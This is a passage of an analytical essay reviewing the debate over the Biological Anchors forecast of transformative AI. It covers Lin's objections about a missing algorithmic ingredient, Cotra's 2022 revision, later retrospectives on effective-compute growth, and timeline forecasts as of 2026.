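In the 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity, had criticized biological forecasts in general. He argued that the first human-level AI would probably use computation so differently from brains, evolution or current networks that the amounts they use are little help in predicting when it will arrive. He recalled that around 2006 he had dismissed an estimate based on evolution as absurdly large. In his view, its main appeal was that people could make it without any idea of how to design a mind.

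Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report is more useful for bounding timelines than for pinpointing them. Once a route to TAI becomes affordable, someone can take that route or any cheaper one discovered by then, so a new method can bring the date forward but not delay it. If Yudkowsky was right that better methods would come first, the report's date is too late as an estimate but still holds as an upper bound.

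Karnofsky found only one passage in the dialogue that disputed the bound itself. In it, Yudkowsky doubted that the architecture of OpenAI's GPT models could ever reach human-level intelligence, and guessed that the gains from scaling it would level off at about the ability he expected GPT-4 to have. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar architecture probably would work, given enormous computation and decades of further innovation. Models have since become much more capable than GPT-4, which supports Karnofsky's view, although they also rely on newer training methods.

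Lin objects to treating evolution's computation as an upper bound. Karnofsky's argument requires at least one method of developing TAI that would work with a known amount of computation. Yudkowsky considered rerunning evolution a wasteful method, whereas Lin doubted that anyone knows how to do it. If she is right, TAI could still require a breakthrough even after 1e41 FLOP becomes affordable. Ahuja and Schmidt report that she could imagine such breakthroughs taking much longer than 30 years, while Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to bring TAI sooner.

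Ahuja and Schmidt also describe a counterargument to Yudkowsky from Carl Shulman and another commenter. On this view, researchers tend to find good algorithms soon after they get the computation to run them, so new paradigms rarely delay progress for long. If the pattern continues, abundant computation would also help researchers find whatever 2020 algorithms lack. This is a reasonable basis for a soft upper bound, but it rests on the history of AI research, not on how much computation evolution used.

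## How the review was received and what it means for timelines

The contest judges thought Lin had attacked the right part of the forecast. They called her objections central, not nitpicking, and wrote that if the forecast was misleading or uninformative, "this may well be why". They also praised her clear writing on a difficult technical subject and her openness about what she was unsure of or found confusing.

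The judges complained that the review did little for people who have to make decisions now. Lin asked which of Cotra's arguments were strong enough to compel a reader, but someone choosing a career or awarding grants needs some view of timelines before such arguments exist. The judges would have liked her to discuss how likely small extensions of current architectures were to scale, and how likely one of the first few evolutionary approaches was to work.

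One panelist, writing in a personal capacity, singled out the review and reported being less convinced than before that the evolution anchor predicts TAI by 2100. That change has only a small effect on the forecast, because the evolution anchor has a tenth of the weight and on its own gave only about an even chance of TAI this century. Dropping it lowers the probability of TAI by 2100 by about five percentage points and barely changes the probability by 2052, when 1e41 FLOP would still be far out of reach. Lin's first objection matters much more, because it concerns the neural network anchors.

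### A disagreement about priors

The most useful discussion took place under Lin's LessWrong post. A commenter restated her case as the single hypothesis that the brain has some feature that current algorithms lack and that an imitation of evolution would not find. In the commenter's view, the whole dispute depended on how probable this felt. Lin seemed to give it about 50% and Cotra 10%. The commenter thought even 5% was generous, given the history of AI progress and what neuroscientists know about the brain.

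Lin agreed with this description, including the 50%, which was the commenter's reading of her review. Cotra could not see how anyone would defend that figure. Lin added that as long as the amount of "special sauce" is a free parameter, uncertainty about it may dominate the debate over timelines. People who think the amount is large may be unmoved by all of Cotra's calculations. Lin thought it was fairly large and wanted research to estimate it.

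A simple formula, which neither Lin nor Cotra used, shows what depends on this parameter:

P(TAI by year T) = (1 − s) × C(T)

Here s is the chance that TAI needs an ingredient nobody can obtain this century, and C(T) is the forecast's probability for year T if there is no such ingredient. Cotra set s at 10%. Dividing her results for 2031, 2052 and 2100 (10%, 50% and almost 80%) by 1 − s, or 0.9, gives a C of about 0.11, 0.56 and 0.89.

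| s | Who holds it | TAI by 2031 | TAI by 2052 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | The commenter, as a generous figure | 11% | 53% | 84% |
| 10% | Cotra | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 25% | Cotra's limit of what seemed clearly defensible | 8% | 42% | 67% |
| 50% | Lin, as the commenter read her | 6% | 28% | 44% |

With s at 50%, the model does not reach even odds this century. The same is true for any s above about 44%, regardless of the other inputs for the years before 2100.

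The formula leaves out the possibility that researchers will discover the ingredient. Including it adds a term s × D(T), where D(T) is the chance that by year T somebody has found the ingredient and can afford to train a model that uses it. If s and D(2100) are both 50%, the figure for 2100 rises from 44% to 69%. So someone who accepts Lin's doubts still needs to estimate how quickly breakthroughs happen.

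Lin also wrote of an amount of special sauce, but the formula treats it as all or nothing. A feature that networks lack might only make them less efficient, so that training takes, say, a hundred times more computation. That would delay TAI without ruling it out. Multiplying the whole curve by 1 − s also applies the same doubt to every anchor. A reader who mainly distrusts the evolution anchor would lower the curve more in later years than in earlier ones.

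### Cotra's revision of 2022

Cotra does not seem to have replied to Lin publicly. The closest thing to a reply is *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which she published in August 2022, four months after Lin wrote the review. In it, she gave TAI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She attributed most of the change in her forecast to further thought and conversations rather than to events.

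The most important change was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost any job a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research work would be enough, because the faster progress would soon produce systems that could do the rest. If building an AI scientist would otherwise take ten years, and automated research made progress ten times faster, it would take one year.

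Such a model could learn from the huge stock of existing code, with short horizons. Cotra had favoured longer horizons because she assumed the model must pick up new skills as efficiently as a person, but she no longer assumed this. Her change of view bears directly on Lin's first objection, because human-like efficiency in learning is an obvious candidate for a missing ingredient. Cotra had seen little evidence in two years that models were acquiring it, but she now expected the first transformative systems to manage without it. She expected more efficient learning to come later, perhaps from algorithms that AI systems had written.

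Several smaller changes also made her dates earlier. She added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, and she found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had estimated.

Cotra wrote only a short paragraph on whether 2020 algorithms could scale at all. Deep learning had not "hit a wall" in the two years since her report, so her confidence that they could rose modestly from the original 80%. In the formula, she lowered s slightly and changed C much more.

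Cotra openly acknowledged two possible biases. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to revise it slowly. Most of her friends also expected TAI soon, and she had constantly heard that her dates were too late. Criticism that they were too early, such as Lin's review, was very rare.

### Which inputs were wrong

Three and a half years later, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander traced the forecast's error to the growth of effective compute, the computation in the largest training runs multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He relied on a comparison by John Crox, who had found from Epoch AI's data that effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's inputs implied 3.6-fold. Her assumptions about spending and hardware prices had been close. Most of the gap came from algorithms improving faster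 than she had assumed, though she had also ignored the lengthening of training runs.

Such a gap compounds over time, as can be seen in a rough calculation. OpenAI used about 1e23 FLOP to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. The medium-horizon network, which Alexander considers the most plausible anchor, needs about 3e34 FLOP, or 11.5 orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes about 21 years to increase by that much. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes about 11 years, which moves the date from about 2041 to 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once budgets became very large. Crox used a fuller model, Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors, and got 2030.

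Cotra had extrapolated mainly from image classifiers. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of progress differs tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, and hard ones such as advancing the frontier.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for using single values for rates like this one instead of probability distributions. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now standard. Hobbhahn's correction widens the forecast towards earlier dates and Lin's towards later ones, but the two are compatible because a forecast can be overconfident in both directions.

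Alexander's argument that the anchors themselves have held up is less convincing. He compares Cotra's horizons with measurements by METR, a nonprofit that rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a person would need. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so he rules out the shortest horizon. But Cotra's horizons concern feedback during training. A model might learn from feedback every few seconds and still complete tasks that would take a person days, so the horizon that training TAI requires cannot be inferred from METR's results.

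A rebuttal on LessWrong defended Yudkowsky's view that the whole method was unsound. Its writer accepted that multiplying rough guesses often works. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one guess is off by an infinite factor, so is the result, and averaging over several anchors only hides the problem. A missing ingredient would be an error of this kind, because no amount of computation could make up for it.

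The writer also credited much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. The training compute for GPT-4 and GPT-5 differed by at most about a factor of ten, while earlier generations had differed by a factor of a hundred. The writer considered the shift to test-time compute the sort of change Yudkowsky had warned about, because it alters the relation between computation and ability that Cotra relied on. Alexander had acknowledged the change but thought it too small to count as a new paradigm.

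Both writers claim more about the anchors than the evidence allows, because nobody can measure how much computation TAI requires until somebody has built it. One asserts in the rebuttal that Cotra got this requirement seriously wrong, while the other, Alexander, finds that her anchors fit how far AI still seems to have to go.

### The number closest to Lin's parameter

One criticism that came out of the retrospective is much closer to Lin's. To judge how far artificial networks lag behind brains, Cotra drew on comparisons between other machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relayed an argument from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. If he is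 right, the forecast's main allowance for the shortcomings of 2020 algorithms hardly depended on the algorithms themselves.

A defender of Bio Anchors had already conceded part of this. In late 2025 Yudkowsky published a post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asking readers to challenge his belief that mistaken views, including overly long timelines, had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. The defender replied that Bio Anchors and its successors were the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others, but found the evidence for a constant gap between natural and artificial designs very small and fragile. They suggested checking whether the gap looked the same with the technology of 1950 or 2000. Nobody seems to have published such a check, which would be a modest start on the research Lin asked for.

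The defender also attributed the late date mainly to a different fault, which was that Cotra left out how much AI would speed up its own development before TAI arrived. Alexander thinks that effect had barely begun by early 2026, so it cannot explain much of the error up to then. It may matter more in the years that remain.

### Forecasts in 2026

The corrections to growth rates all change C but not s. If they move the forecast's 50% point from 2052 to 2030, as Crox's result suggests, C for 2030 rises from about 0.1 to 0.56, and someone with s = 50% should raise the chance of TAI by 2030 from about 5% to 28%. Lowering s to 5% as well would raise that chance only to 53%. For forecasts of the next few years, then, the dispute about growth rates has mattered more than the dispute about a missing ingredient, and Lin's claim that her parameter may dominate holds mainly for later in the century.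 The judges had asked what people should do in the meantime. On these estimates, even a reader who shares all of Lin's doubts has reason to prepare for an early date.

Most published forecasts now give early dates. In February 2026 Alexander wrote that opinions ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates came from people who expect the current paradigm to prove fruitless. One would expect this split if Lin is right about the parameter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Its model had originally predicted the arrival of an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

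A minority still expects language models to be missing something. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that superintelligence will come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI. It guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance assume it will come from language models.

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, proposed a specific candidate for the ingredient in a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Adam Marblestone*). Training a language model reduces a simple measure of error, called a loss function, based on how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many complicated loss functions, which apply to different areas and switch on at different stages of development. If he is right, the ingredient lies in what a network is trained to learn, and a theory of architectures like the one Lin hoped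 for could leave it out.

The case against special sauce has also become more detailed. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a 2026 essay on the site Gwern.net, points out that researchers have been proposing learning rules modelled on the brain since 1949. None has outperformed backpropagation, the usual method of calculating how to adjust a network's weights, and many have done worse. This is good evidence against a superior learning rule but weaker evidence against Marblestone's idea, because backpropagation can work with almost any loss function.

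### What an early or late date would show

Lin gave reasons to move probability towards later dates or towards no TAI this century, but so far the forecast has erred in the opposite direction and the dates have moved closer. That error came from growth rates, which her two objections were not about, so it does not refute them. The stronger evidence against a high s is that models kept improving as effective compute grew.

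A late arrival would support Lin only weakly. Suppose Cotra's original curve were right and 2052 passed without TAI. By Bayes' rule, someone who started with s at 10% should then raise it to 20%, and someone who started at 50% should raise it to 69%. The two would still disagree, and regulation or a shortage of chips might explain the delay just as well. A fairer test than the date would be whether models still fell short after training runs had reached the anchors' estimates of the computation required.

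If TAI arrives early, whether Lin's first objection was right will depend on how the system works. If it is a language model built with familiar methods and more computation, that would be strong evidence against the objection. If it needed a new architecture or learning rule, she would have been right that the algorithms of 2020 lacked something, even though researchers, or their AI systems, found it quickly. Her second objection would remain untested in either case, since nobody would use 1e41 FLOP to rerun evolution after a method that needed less computation had worked.
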